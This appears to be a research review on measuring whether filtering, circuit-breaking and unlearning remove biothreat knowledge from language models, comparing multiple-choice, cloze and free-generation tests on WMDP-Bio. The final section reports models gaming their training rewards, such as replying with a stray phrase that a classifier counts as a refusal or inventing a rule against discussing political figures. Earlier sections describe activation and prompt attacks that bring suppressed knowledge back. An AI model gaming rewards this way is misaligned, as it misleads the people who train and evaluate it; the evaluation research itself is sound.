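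On WMDP-Bio, the three models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, or 31.81% of the set. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the clues must be concentrated in particular questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and kept the other 868 as a fairer test. One of the models, Llama 3.3, is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

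The table compares these models with the team's own, which were given the questions as usual. The "weakly filtered" model had some flagged documents restored to its training data for the last part of training. The scores of the three larger models on the 868 questions are calculated from their overall scores.

| Model | Question shown? | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
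| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 54.67% | 100% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 51.38% | 100% | 28.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | No | 50.12% | 100% | 26.8% |
| Unfiltered | Yes | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strongly filtered | Yes | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weakly filtered | Yes | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

One of the figures for the strongly filtered model must be slightly wrong, because its scores on the two subsets average to 39.3%, not 39.91%. The difference is eight questions and doesn't affect the argument.

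On the full WMDP-Bio set, Llama 3.3 scored higher when it saw only the answer options than the unfiltered model did when it saw the questions too. Both filtered models scored lower than a rule that always picks the longest option. A score of 40% on the full set is therefore not evidence of biological knowledge, even though it is far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

However, some of the 405 questions probably have options that a model can only tell apart if it knows some biology. Strong filtering reduced the model's correct answers by 98 on these questions and by 74 on the other 868. If the 405 required no biology, removing biology documents should have made little difference. By dropping them, O'Brien and colleagues made the test harder to guess, but they also removed more than half of the filter's measured effect.

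### Ten points above chance

Even on the 868 questions, the strongly filtered model scored almost ten points above chance. Luck can't explain this. The standard error of a pure guesser's score on 868 four-option questions is about 1.5 percentage points, which gives

$$\frac{0.3468 - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 868}} \approx \frac{0.0968}{0.0147} \approx 6.6$$

standard errors above 25%. The weakly filtered model is about six above. So a model whose developers removed every document they had flagged still does something right on these questions.

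A model that could eliminate one wrong option on every question and guessed among the other three would average 33.3% without knowing any of the answers. Both filtered models score within one standard error of that.

More generally, suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate *g*. Its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, and so

$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - g}{1 - g}$$

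If *g* is 25%, the strongly filtered model knows 13% of the answers. If *g* is 33.5%, which is what Llama 3.3 managed without the questions, the model knows about 2%. The same change lowers the estimate for the unfiltered model from 24% to 15%. The difference between the two models stays at 11 to 13 points, so comparing a model with a reference is much safer than comparing it with chance. (This does assume that filtering left *g* alone, and a model with less biology may also be worse at guessing.)

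It is less clear what the filtered models are using. Some shortcuts certainly remain in the 868 questions, because Llama 3.3 got a third of them right from the options alone. Its true success rate may be higher, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the 868 by removing questions that Llama 3.3 and the other two models had answered, which lowers those three models' scores but not necessarily those of other models. However, Llama 3.3 is ten times the size of the filtered models and may be much better at finding clues.

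The filtered models could also reason from the ordinary biology that the filter let through. A model with general knowledge of how cells and viruses work can often rule out wrong options without knowing the right one. This is real knowledge, but the developers did not mean to remove it.

Or the filter may have missed relevant documents. Its 98% success rate was measured largely on scientific papers, whereas most of the training text came from the web. The scores of differently filtered models give a little evidence against this explanation. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page that accompanies the released models, lists four that combine the strong and weak filters in different ways across the two stages of training. They scored between 34% and 37% on the 868 questions. The strong filter removes more documents, but using it in both stages gave no lower a score (35.37% in this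 listing) than using the weak filter in both (35.25%). However, a document with too few blocklist terms would probably get past either filter, so leaks of that kind could still account for part of the score.

Two side experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that guessing matters more than leaks. In one, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false facts and added the rewritten papers to the last stage of training. They expected this to lower the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions, but it often raised them. False facts shouldn't teach a model the right answers, so the team suspects that training on text that resembled biology writing made the models better at using clues in the questions. In the other, they searched for changes to the models' internal activations that would produce right answers on 32 separate questions. These changes raised the filtered models'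 multiple-choice scores but did not work when the options were hidden, which again looks more like better test-taking than recovered facts.

Shortcuts and ordinary biology therefore seem enough to explain the ten points, with missed documents as a possible minor contributor. An outsider can use the filtered models' score of 34% to 35%, rather than 25%, as a rough baseline for ignorance on this test. This baseline applies only to models of about this size and ability, because a much larger model with equally clean training data would probably score higher by guessing better.

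### Lack of practice and scrambled options

The filtered models might score lower because they had less practice with the multiple-choice format. Biology exam questions contain many blocklist terms, so filtering could have removed examples of the format along with the facts. The scores might then understate the models' knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, screened with the blocklist. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered one from 33.87% to 35.83%. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed just under ten. If the filtered model had lacked practice with multiple-choice questions, it should have gained more than the unfiltered one. Both models had also already trained on Flan, a collection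 of instruction exercises that includes many multiple-choice questions.

This answers the objection well for general practice with the format. The blocklist removed biology questions here too, so practice with those in particular might still help. But such questions would also teach biology, so it would be unclear whether format practice or new knowledge had raised the score.

Circuit-breaking creates the opposite problem, because it can destroy a model's ability to guess. EleutherAI reports that the strongly filtered model scored 35.37% on the 868 questions before circuit-breaking and 25.00% afterwards. That model had little dangerous knowledge to suppress, but the answer options are biological text too, so the scrambling probably also removed the model's general knowledge of biology and its ability to use the clues.

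As a result, multiple-choice accuracy can rank models' knowledge in the wrong order. The unfiltered model with circuit-breaking scored 29.49%, well below the filtered models, even though it had trained on all of the dangerous material. The WikiText training showed that its knowledge was only suppressed.

### When guessing takes knowledge

An option-only test is often treated as a detector of bad questions, but a model may need considerable knowledge to pass it. <br>

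In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers also read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote while answering. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, looked for patterns or tried to reconstruct the missing question.

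When a model tried to reconstruct the question on ARC and answered correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence. Still, it fits the filtered models' heavy losses on the 405 questions, since a model that knows some virology can work out what four options about viruses have in common more easily than a model that knows none.

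A stricter definition of a shortcut would allow for this. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they reconstruct differs from the real one. GPT-5, the best of its automatic judges, agreed with human labels on 82% of questions. Labelling every question as sound would have matched them on 64%. Some of the 405 questions might return to the test under this rule.

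Option-only tests can also miss clues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy from the options alone on MMMU-Pro, a set of picture questions with ten options each. It also finds that a model does better at this after training on the task than when only prompted. O'Brien and colleagues only prompted their three models, so the 868 questions may contain clues that none of the models used.

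None of this proves that a model uses the clues when it can see the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to detect models that rely on the answer options, and found no such reliance in 12 models. This is reassuring for tests of things that models mostly know, but less so for tests of filtered or unlearned models, because a model that has never learned a fact has little except the clues to go on.

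### Writing options that give less away

Even with short, believable options, a model could still guess the answer to the Varnholt question. Suppose the writer shortens the right answer to "A goods train began to arrive on Wednesdays" and replaces the others with a rival market on Mondays, a court that sat in the square on Mondays and a cattle sale there on Mondays. Only the right answer mentions Wednesday, so a model that picks the odd one out will still be right.

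Real questions have this flaw too. In *Test-Time Reasoners*, Balepur and colleagues describe a question about exothermic reactions, which give off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because the other items belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

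Some recent benchmarks include routine checks for such clues. When the right option is the longest, *MedQA-MM* (2026) has GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong options until at least one is five or more characters longer than the right one. The instructions tell the model to leave a question alone if a change might alter its medical meaning. *EgoTools* (2026), a benchmark about tool use in videos, compares the length of each right answer with the average and spread of the wrong answers' lengths. It also checks for near-duplicate options and wording that overlaps too much with the question.

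Repairs to multiple-choice tests often introduce new faults. Balepur and colleagues audited 12 benchmarks for *BenchMarker* and found that the extra options language models had written for MMLU-Pro, which were meant to be wrong, lowered accuracy as intended, but some were implausible and some were correct. A lower score after a repair therefore does not by itself show that the test measures knowledge better. According to *Answer Matching*, options written by language models also seem to make the problem of shortcuts worse.

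Adding many more options makes lucky guesses rare. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) finds that models with near-perfect scores on short lists often do much worse on lists of a hundred, mostly because similar options are hard to tell apart, not because the prompt is longer. Long lists therefore make it less likely that a lucky guess is mistaken for suppressed knowledge, but they may also miss weak knowledge, since a model that knows a fact weakly may fail to pick it out from 99 similar wrong answers.

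Removing the options shows how much they helped. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long online discussions, accuracy fell by only 7.6 points when 18 models had to write their own answers, and the ranking of the models did not change. But those answers are in the discussion the model has just read, so the result is weak evidence about facts that a model must recall.

When someone claims to have filtered a model, the most useful check is to measure how well that model guesses. The tester can show it the options without the question, or pair each question with another question's options, as in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). A model that depends on the question should then fall to chance, so one that still favors the marked answer is using the options. Both checks work through an ordinary interface. On the 868 questions, the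 filtered models' option-only scores would help show how much of their ten points comes from the options alone, although a model could also earn some of those points by reasoning from general biology.

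## Multiple choice compared with cloze

If visible options help a model guess answers it doesn't know, cloze tests should remove that help by hiding the options. O'Brien and colleagues used a cloze prompt made up of an instruction to complete a biology question with the correct answer, the question itself, and "Answer:". The filtered models had beaten chance by about ten points on multiple choice, but they scored at chance on the cloze version. However, cloze scoring has its own faults, and a model that knows the answer can also score low.

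### How cloze picks an answer

The cloze score of an option is its log-probability divided by its length, and the option with the highest score is taken as the model's answer. For example, the right answer to "Where did Napoleon die?" is the island of Saint Helena. The token probabilities in this example are invented.

| Option | Probability of each token in turn | Product | Log of the product | Log per token |
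|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the island of Saint Helena | 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 0.5, 0.98 | 0.0186 | −3.98 | −0.66 |
| Paris | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Elba | 0.03 | 0.03 | −3.51 | −3.51 |
| On the island of Corsica | 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0019 | −6.27 | −1.25 |

Without the correction, "Paris" wins because it is short. Dividing by the number of tokens puts the right answer first.

Correcting for length can also make a wrong answer win. Suppose the test's writer had worded the right answer as just "Saint Helena", with token probabilities of 0.06 and 0.98. Its total probability would be 0.059, about 30 times that of "On the island of Corsica". But its score per token would be −1.42, below Corsica's −1.25. The words "the island of" are easy to predict, so they barely lower the wrong answer's total probability but raise its average score per token. Dividing by the number of characters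 instead would rank "Saint Helena" first again, at −0.24 against −0.26. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, note that researchers use both units. O'Brien and colleagues say that they correct for length, but not which unit they use.

Neither unit corrects for probability being split among different phrasings of the same answer. A model that is almost sure of the answer could still begin its reply in many ways, such as "Saint Helena", "St Helena", "He died on Saint Helena" or "Napoleon died in exile on a British island in the South Atlantic". These might add up to 80%, while the exact words on the test get the 1.9% in the table. A wrong answer such as "Paris" can also be phrased in different ways, but if the model is more likely to give it as the bare word, a larger share of its probability counts. Multiple choice avoids this problem because all phrasings of an answer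 lead to the same letter. Many WMDP-Bio answers are whole sentences that could be reworded in many ways, so cloze is likely to miss some of a model's knowledge about them.

### The filtered models fall to chance

O'Brien and colleagues built the cloze set by removing questions that make no sense without their answer options. OpenAI's o3 model identified 197 of these, which left 1,076. The table gives the results for the unfiltered model and the four filtered ones.

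| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the last stage | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Cloze (1,076 questions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 6.6 points |
| Strong | Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 10.9 points |
| Strong | Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 7.2 points |
| Weak | Weak | 35.25% | 25.74% | 9.5 points |
| Weak | Strong | 36.75% | 25.19% | 11.6 points |

Guessing on cloze would give a score with a standard error of about 1.3 points. All four filtered models scored within 1.4 standard errors of chance (25%), while the unfiltered model scored more than eight standard errors above it. Filtering lowered cloze scores by 10 to 12 points, compared with 6 to 9 on multiple choice. Cloze therefore shows the effect of the filter more clearly, even though the unfiltered model scores lower on cloze than on multiple choice.

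The unfiltered model also has the smallest gap between the two formats. Someone who took a wide gap as a sign of hidden knowledge would therefore suspect all four filtered models more than the unfiltered model, which was trained on all the data.

These differences don't reflect format alone, because the two sets contain different questions. They share at least 671, but at least 208 of the cloze questions come from the 405 that larger models had guessed from the options alone. The filtered models would probably have scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the cloze questions than they did on the 868 multiple-choice questions. The strongly filtered model got about 40% on the full multiple-choice set, so its gap between formats on the same facts may be closer to 15 points than 11.

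### How circuit-breaking works

The filtered models show what ignorance looks like in both formats. For suppression, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit-breaking to the unfiltered model. The method adds small trainable pieces, called low-rank adapters, to the existing weights. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the altered model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than *W*, and training changes only these. O'Brien and colleagues put adapters in six of the model's 32 layers.

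The training has two aims. On harmless text, the activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) should stay as they were. On text about the forbidden subject, they should become orthogonal to what they were. If **h** is the list of activations before the change and **h**′ the list afterwards, this means that

$$\cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}') = \frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{h}'}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{h}' \rVert} = 0$$

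A later layer that reads a fact from the old direction should then get no signal. But the original weights remain underneath the adapters, so it is less surprising that training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit-breaking combined with latent adversarial training. Each step of this training searches for a change to the model's activations that would bring out the unwanted answer, adjusting the change four times, and then trains the model to withstand it. Circuit-breaking performed about equally well overall with or without this addition, though the combination tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

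### How large is the crossing?

The circuit-broken models scored lower than the filtered ones on multiple choice. After circuit-breaking, the unfiltered model scored 29.49%, which is 5.9 points lower than the model with strong filtering throughout and 4.5 points lower than the one with strong and then weak filtering. If we treat the scores as independent, these differences are 2.6 and 2.0 standard errors.

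On cloze the order reverses, and the filtered models score lower than the circuit-broken ones. O'Brien and colleagues call the difference slight on both formats. They report the circuit-broken models' cloze scores only in a bar chart, and their error bars show the spread over repeated attacks but not the uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

If circuit-breaking did not improve the model's knowledge, its cloze score should be no higher than the unfiltered model's 36.34%, which is about 12 points above the filtered models. A "slight" difference is presumably much smaller than that. With 1,076 questions, two models' scores must differ by nearly four points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the circuit-broken model's lead on cloze could be partly or wholly due to chance. This would be easy to check, because O'Brien and colleagues have released the models and the cloze questions.

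The same pattern appeared when the team attacked the models by altering their internal activations. Circuit-breaking with adversarial training resisted the attack better than filtering did on multiple choice, but the reverse was true on cloze. This result gives the pattern some support, but it comes from the same few models and pool of questions.

### Why the scores might cross

Multiple-choice questions help a model that lacks the facts by showing it the answer options, which cloze hides. This is the best-supported explanation for the filtered models' side of the crossing, given the high scores that larger models got from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that something similar happens with the attacks on activations.

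Circuit-breaking also seems to damage guessing. It lowered the strongly filtered model's multiple-choice score by 10.4 points, compared with 13.5 for the unfiltered model, so perhaps three quarters of the unfiltered model's loss was unrelated to the dangerous material.

The same two models give a rough estimate of how much knowledge survived circuit-breaking. The unfiltered model led the strongly filtered one by 7.6 points before circuit-breaking and by 4.5 points afterwards. On multiple choice, it therefore kept more than half of the advantage it had gained from the dangerous documents. The standard error of the 4.5-point lead is about two points, so the share could easily be much smaller or larger.

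The answer options themselves may also trigger the suppression. One cloze question, which asks what "disseminating factor" might make a bacterium more harmful, contains few technical terms. A multiple-choice version would add four answers full of them, and circuit-breaking disrupts a model's processing of such text. This is conjecture, although it fits the circuit-broken models' failure to use answers supplied in a passage. A tester could check it by adding irrelevant virology text to the cloze prompts. If the circuit-broken models' scores fell and the unfiltered model's did not, the explanation would be much more plausible.

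Cloze may also help the suppressed model more than it seems to. To score "SpyCEP from Streptococcus pyogenes", the right answer to that question, the tester feeds the model the answer one token at a time and records the probability the model assigns to each next token. The earlier tokens might cue a model with some remaining knowledge to recover the rest, though this too is conjecture. The filtered models get the same cues and stay at chance, so the cues alone are not enough to identify the right answer.

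The crossing may partly reflect the choice of questions. The multiple-choice set leaves out the 405 easily guessed questions, on which filtering had its largest effect, while the cloze set keeps at least half of them. A test that includes more of these questions will make filtering look more effective compared with any other method. Running both formats on the questions the two sets share would remove this doubt.

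### Which format ordinary models do better on

Ordinary models also score very differently on the two formats. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The table gives the average scores on eight benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples. The last column is a count based on their results for each model.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Chance | Multiple choice | Cloze | Models that did better on multiple choice |
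|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 25% | 89.1% | 62.6% | 22 of 22 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 25% | 77.8% | 41.5% | 22 of 22 |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 25% | 63.6% | 40.1% | 22 of 22 |
| OpenBookQA | Science facts combined with reasoning | 25% | 73.5% | 43.9% | 22 of 22 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 20% | 69.4% | 39.7% | 22 of 22 |
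| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of a story | 25% | 34.4% | 70.8% | 1 of 22 |
| PIQA | How to carry out a physical task | 50% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 2 of 22 |
| WinoGrande | Which person or thing fits a gap in a sentence | 50% | 58.1% | 65.6% | 3 of 22 |

Models always scored higher with multiple choice on the five benchmarks that resemble a knowledge test, and nearly always scored higher with cloze on the three that ask for a continuation. Lee and colleagues suggest that cloze suits continuations because models learn by predicting what comes next in a text. WMDP-Bio is much closer to a knowledge test, so we should expect an ordinary model to score higher on it when the prompt includes the options.

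O'Brien and colleagues tested six other open models about the size of their own, and all six scored between 11 and 18 points higher on the 868 multiple-choice questions than on the cloze set. Models can also rank differently on the two formats. Gemma-3 4B beat the team's unfiltered model by nine points on multiple choice, but both scored about 36% on cloze.

The gap tends to be wider in more capable models. On MMLU, Lee and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B scored 42% on multiple choice and 34% on cloze, a gap of 8 points, while Qwen3-14B-Base scored 79% and 43%, a gap of 36 points. A small never-trained reference would therefore be a poor guide to the gap to expect in a large model.

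Some of these comparisons are unfair to cloze. Lee and colleagues kept questions that refer to their options, such as "Which of the following…", and their cloze prompt contains only the question, without the "Answer:" that ends the multiple-choice prompt. On CommonsenseQA, adding a single worked example raised Qwen3-8B-Base's cloze score from 31% to 71%, while its multiple-choice score stayed at about 85%. The gap shrank from 55 points to 14, and one example is very unlikely to have taught the model that much common sense.

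Examples can also close the gap when a model does better on cloze than on multiple choice. Mistral-Small-24B-Base scored 25% on HellaSwag in multiple choice, which is chance, and 81% on cloze. With one example its multiple-choice score rose to 75%, and with five it passed 81%. The model could evidently already recognize the right continuations but had failed to answer with a letter. With ten examples, multiple choice beat cloze in eight models on HellaSwag and in twelve on PIQA.

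Misunderstanding the prompt probably isn't the only reason the filtered models scored at chance on cloze, because the unfiltered model saw the same prompts and scored 36%. O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models 16 worked examples, and report that filtering held up well against this and other prompt-based attacks, especially on cloze.

Lee and colleagues go further and argue that choosing the better format for each question reveals a model's hidden abilities. They trained a classifier to make the choice, and it raised average scores by six to seven points on the three continuation benchmarks, compared with using the better format throughout. But they describe the classifier's input as including the position of the right answer, and this could explain the gains. Llama-3.2-1B got 25% on HellaSwag in multiple choice, as it would by always answering with the same letter, and 62.7% on cloze.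 A classifier that picked multiple choice whenever that letter was right, and cloze otherwise, would score

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.627 \approx 0.72$$

Lee and colleagues report 71.8%. The same calculation gives 88.3% for PIQA, which has two options, and they report 88.4%. If this is what happened, the classifier found no hidden ability.

An outsider could make a similar mistake by counting a fact as known if the model gets it right in either format. A model that guesses independently on two four-option tests will be right at least once on about 44% of the facts.

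### Gaps with and without a reference model

On its own, a higher score on multiple choice than on cloze is very weak evidence of either suppressed or absent knowledge, because models that never learned the subject and ordinary models trained on it both show this gap on WMDP-Bio. If the tester has a reference model of similar ability that never trained on the subject, they can compare the suspect model with it in each format separately. The cloze comparison is more useful, because a suspect model that scores well above the reference on cloze has knowledge that the reference lacks.

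Even without a reference, a score well above 25% on the WMDP-Bio cloze set is better evidence of knowledge than the same score on multiple choice, because guessing did not help the filtered models on the cloze set. That result comes from four models of one size, trained by one team, and a stronger model might find clues in the wording that they missed. The score also would not show that anyone had suppressed the knowledge, since the unfiltered model scores 36% with nothing suppressed.

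A higher score on cloze than on multiple choice would be much more unusual. None of the 110 model-benchmark pairs across the five knowledge benchmarks showed one. The crossing compares different models, so it does not prove that circuit-broken models score higher on cloze. For that, the circuit-broken model's cloze score would have to exceed its multiple-choice score of 29.49%.

An outsider who finds a reversed gap should first check that the model can answer with letters, by adding a few worked examples and testing it on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit-breaking did only minor damage to general abilities. If a model handles multiple choice normally in history and physics but does worse on it than on cloze in virology, ignorance or weak knowledge would be an unlikely explanation.

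A multiple-choice score well below that of a comparable reference model is also suspicious, because a model that merely lacks the facts should still be able to guess. But a low score is stronger evidence of tampering than of hidden knowledge, since circuit-breaking lowered even the strongly filtered model's score to chance.

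## Recognizing an answer but not producing it

Multiple choice and cloze both supply the right answer, so the model only has to pick it out. In free generation, very different replies can all count as wrong. The table shows four outcomes for the question "When was Stephen King born?"

| Outcome | Example | What it suggests about the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but fluent answer | "Stephen King was born in 1951." | Usually absent or weak |
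| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Someone probably trained the model to refuse, whether or not it has the fact |
| Nonsense | "born the the of of born" | Something has damaged the model's writing, and the fact may or may not remain |
| Right answer in some samples only | "1947" in 3 replies out of 100 | Weak or suppressed, unless the answer is easy to guess |

The last outcome counts as a failure if the grader looks at only one reply or requires most replies to be right. A model that picks 1947 from a list can produce any of the four outcomes.

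### Equal scores, different replies

Fan and colleagues compared recognition with writing for their twelve unlearning methods. For recognition they used multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP-Bio. For writing they used an entailment score. The unlearned model writes a reply, and a second model judges whether the correct answer follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the share of replies from which the answer follows:

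$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_i \text{ follows from reply}_i\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Unlike with ROUGE, a sentence that matches the reference except for the year gets no credit.

The prompt still lists the four options and gives two worked examples of the expected reply format, such as "C. tiger", so the test isn't quite free generation. A model that knew no biology but could write normally would copy one of the options and be right about a quarter of the time or more. An entailment score near zero is therefore too low to be explained by ignorance alone.

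After unlearning, RMU's multiple-choice accuracy was 27% and NPO's was 28%, which is no real difference on 1,273 questions. Their entailment scores differed considerably, though Fan and colleagues show these only in charts. NPO and related methods generally scored lower than the others, so by this measure they removed the most knowledge. But the NPO model had also lost much of its general ability. It scored 46% on MMLU, against 60% for RMU, and was much worse at following instructions and solving maths problems.

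DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals, left multiple-choice accuracy much higher than NPO and RMU did. The other refusal-based methods did too, but DPO had the lowest entailment score among them. The model still followed instructions and solved maths problems about as well as before. One would expect these results if the model still had the answers but had learned not to write them.

A low multiple-choice score can hide the fact that a model's written answers are incoherent, as one of Fan and colleagues' examples shows. The question was about a risk of obtaining virus particles from synthetic RNA, and the original model correctly wrote "B. Re-creating dangerous pathogens". In multiple choice, the NPO and RMU models both chose D. In written replies, the NPO model repeated "@nate", and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

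The NPO model's "D" means very little. The tester compares only the four option letters, and NPO had pushed their scores close to zero and almost level with one another, while meaningless tokens scored far higher. D scored highest of the four, but the model would not have written any of them. RMU kept the letters' scores in their normal range but changed their order. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* that some low test scores of unlearned models come from replies that are not a valid option letter.

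Nonsense, refusals and confident wrong answers all get an entailment score of zero. The score can show that a model has stopped writing the right answer, but a tester has to read the replies to find out what the model does instead.

Fan and colleagues also trained the unlearned models further on maths problems, film reviews and pairs of sentences to compare. Both scores generally rose, although none of this material teaches virology, so some of the biological knowledge may have survived the unlearning. But the extra training could also have restored the models' ability to choose an option and write it down, which would raise the scores through guessing. Only a rise beyond what a reference model never trained on that knowledge can guess would be clear evidence of recovered knowledge.

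### Nonsense about harmless questions

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) found that unlearned models write nonsense about the forgotten material and also about harmless subjects related to it. They took keywords from the forget texts, had a language model write open questions around them, and dropped any question that the forget texts could help to answer. A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant the reply was incomplete or gibberish. The finding suggests that nonsense doesn't reliably show that a model lacks the answer, since it would then appear mainly in replies about the forgotten material.

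The table shows the share of replies that scored a 1 after unlearning and the change in MMLU accuracy. The original models never scored a 1 on these questions. The RMU row uses a different starting model and forget set from the other three methods, so it is not directly comparable with their rows.

| Method | Replies with the lowest rating | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random replies (LLMU) | 38.5% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
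| Gradient ascent with KL minimization | 75.2% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO with training on retained data | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

The RMU model could not give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to fields such as molecular biology and medicine. It lost only about one point on MMLU, so a tester who relied on multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage.

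On Ko and colleagues' second set of 75 questions, RMU received the lowest rating 98.7% of the time. A figure near 100% was almost guaranteed, because they had trained another model to write questions that drew bad replies and kept the ones that produced gibberish. The result shows that such questions exist, but the 45.7% is a better guide to how common they are, because Ko and colleagues wrote the questions behind it without looking at the unlearned model's replies.

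They describe the damage as a loss of harmless knowledge, and some of that knowledge may be gone. But missing knowledge doesn't normally make a model incoherent. The original Llama-2 knew nothing about TOFU's invented authors, yet its ROUGE score suggests it wrote plausible sentences about them. Nonsense is therefore better evidence that unlearning disrupted the model's writing on the subject than that it removed the knowledge.

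An attempted repair supports this. Ko and colleagues took the LLMU model, which had stopped giving harmful replies to the forget set, and trained it on the harmless questions that had exposed the damage. Ordinary training raised the average rating on the questions near the forget set from 3.5 to 7.5, and harmful replies returned on 10% of the forget set. KL minimization, which presumably pulled the model back towards its original predictions, raised the rating to 7.2, and harmful replies returned on 90%.

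The harmless questions could hardly have taught the model the harmful answers, so it had probably kept much of that material. However, this forget set covers subjects such as drug abuse and weapons, and the measure counts harmful replies whether or not they are correct, so part of what returned may have been the model's tendency to answer rather than refuse.

### Refusing, evading and disclosing

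A model can also avoid an answer in perfectly good English. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, showed how much this behavior depends on what the training rewards. They made Qwen2.5 models of four sizes unlearn ten famous people, one at a time, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes eight answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. If *r_i* is the score of answer *i*, its advantage over the others is

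$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8) + 0.0001}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative advantage. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

Balbastre and colleagues compared four rewards:

- The word-ban reward gives 1 to an answer that contains none of a list of forbidden words about the person, and 0 to any other.
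- The anti-refusal reward also gives 0 for a forbidden word. Otherwise it gives 0.4, plus up to 0.6 more the less the answer looks like a refusal to a classifier.
- The rubric reward uses a language model as judge. It gives full marks to a useful answer about the broader subject that reveals nothing specific to the person.
- The refusal reward simply gives the classifier's probability that the answer is a refusal.

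Large models almost always answered with the facts, so the eight answers often all got the same score. Training with the rubric reward failed for all ten people on the largest model. The team therefore first trained the models briefly on example answers about broader subjects, and all four rewards then worked.

They then asked 60 new questions about each person, took the model's most likely reply to each, and had a separate judge label it. A reply can get more than one label, and "refused or avoided" includes changing the subject. The table gives medians across the ten people for two of the model sizes.

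| Reward | Model size | Refused or avoided | Disclosed facts about the person | Useful on the broader subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ban | 1.5B | 99% | 1% | 2% |
| Word ban | 7B | 18% | 50% | 96% |
| Anti-refusal | 1.5B | 38% | 31% | 98% |
| Anti-refusal | 7B | 46% | 37% | 98% |
| Rubric | 1.5B | 61% | 3% | 99% |
| Rubric | 7B | 78% | 2% | 98% |
| Refusal | 1.5B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | 7B | 95% | 7% | 9% |

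Before any training, the models disclosed facts in essentially every reply, and the median rate of refusal or avoidance was zero.

The small models could satisfy the word ban by refusing nearly everything. The 7B model more often kept talking while avoiding the listed words, but half its replies still revealed facts. With the rubric reward, the models mostly evaded the question. Asked which martial art Bruce Lee created, the 7B model wrote two paragraphs about taekwondo, karate films and fitness. A grader looking for the right answer would mark this as wrong, just like a refusal or an honest mistake.

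The models also exploited loopholes in the rewards. One trained to refuse answered a long question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the classifier labeled a refusal. Another, trained not to refuse, was asked about Karl Marx and explained at length that its rules kept it from discussing political figures, but the classifier did not label this as a refusal.

A standard unlearning benchmark reflected these differences poorly. On the 3B model, the word ban did better on the benchmark, lowering the score for the forgotten people by 0.32, compared with 0.26 for the refusal reward. Yet on the 60 questions, the median disclosure rate was 33% with the word ban and zero with the refusal reward. These results don't contradict each other, because the benchmark asks other kinds of question.

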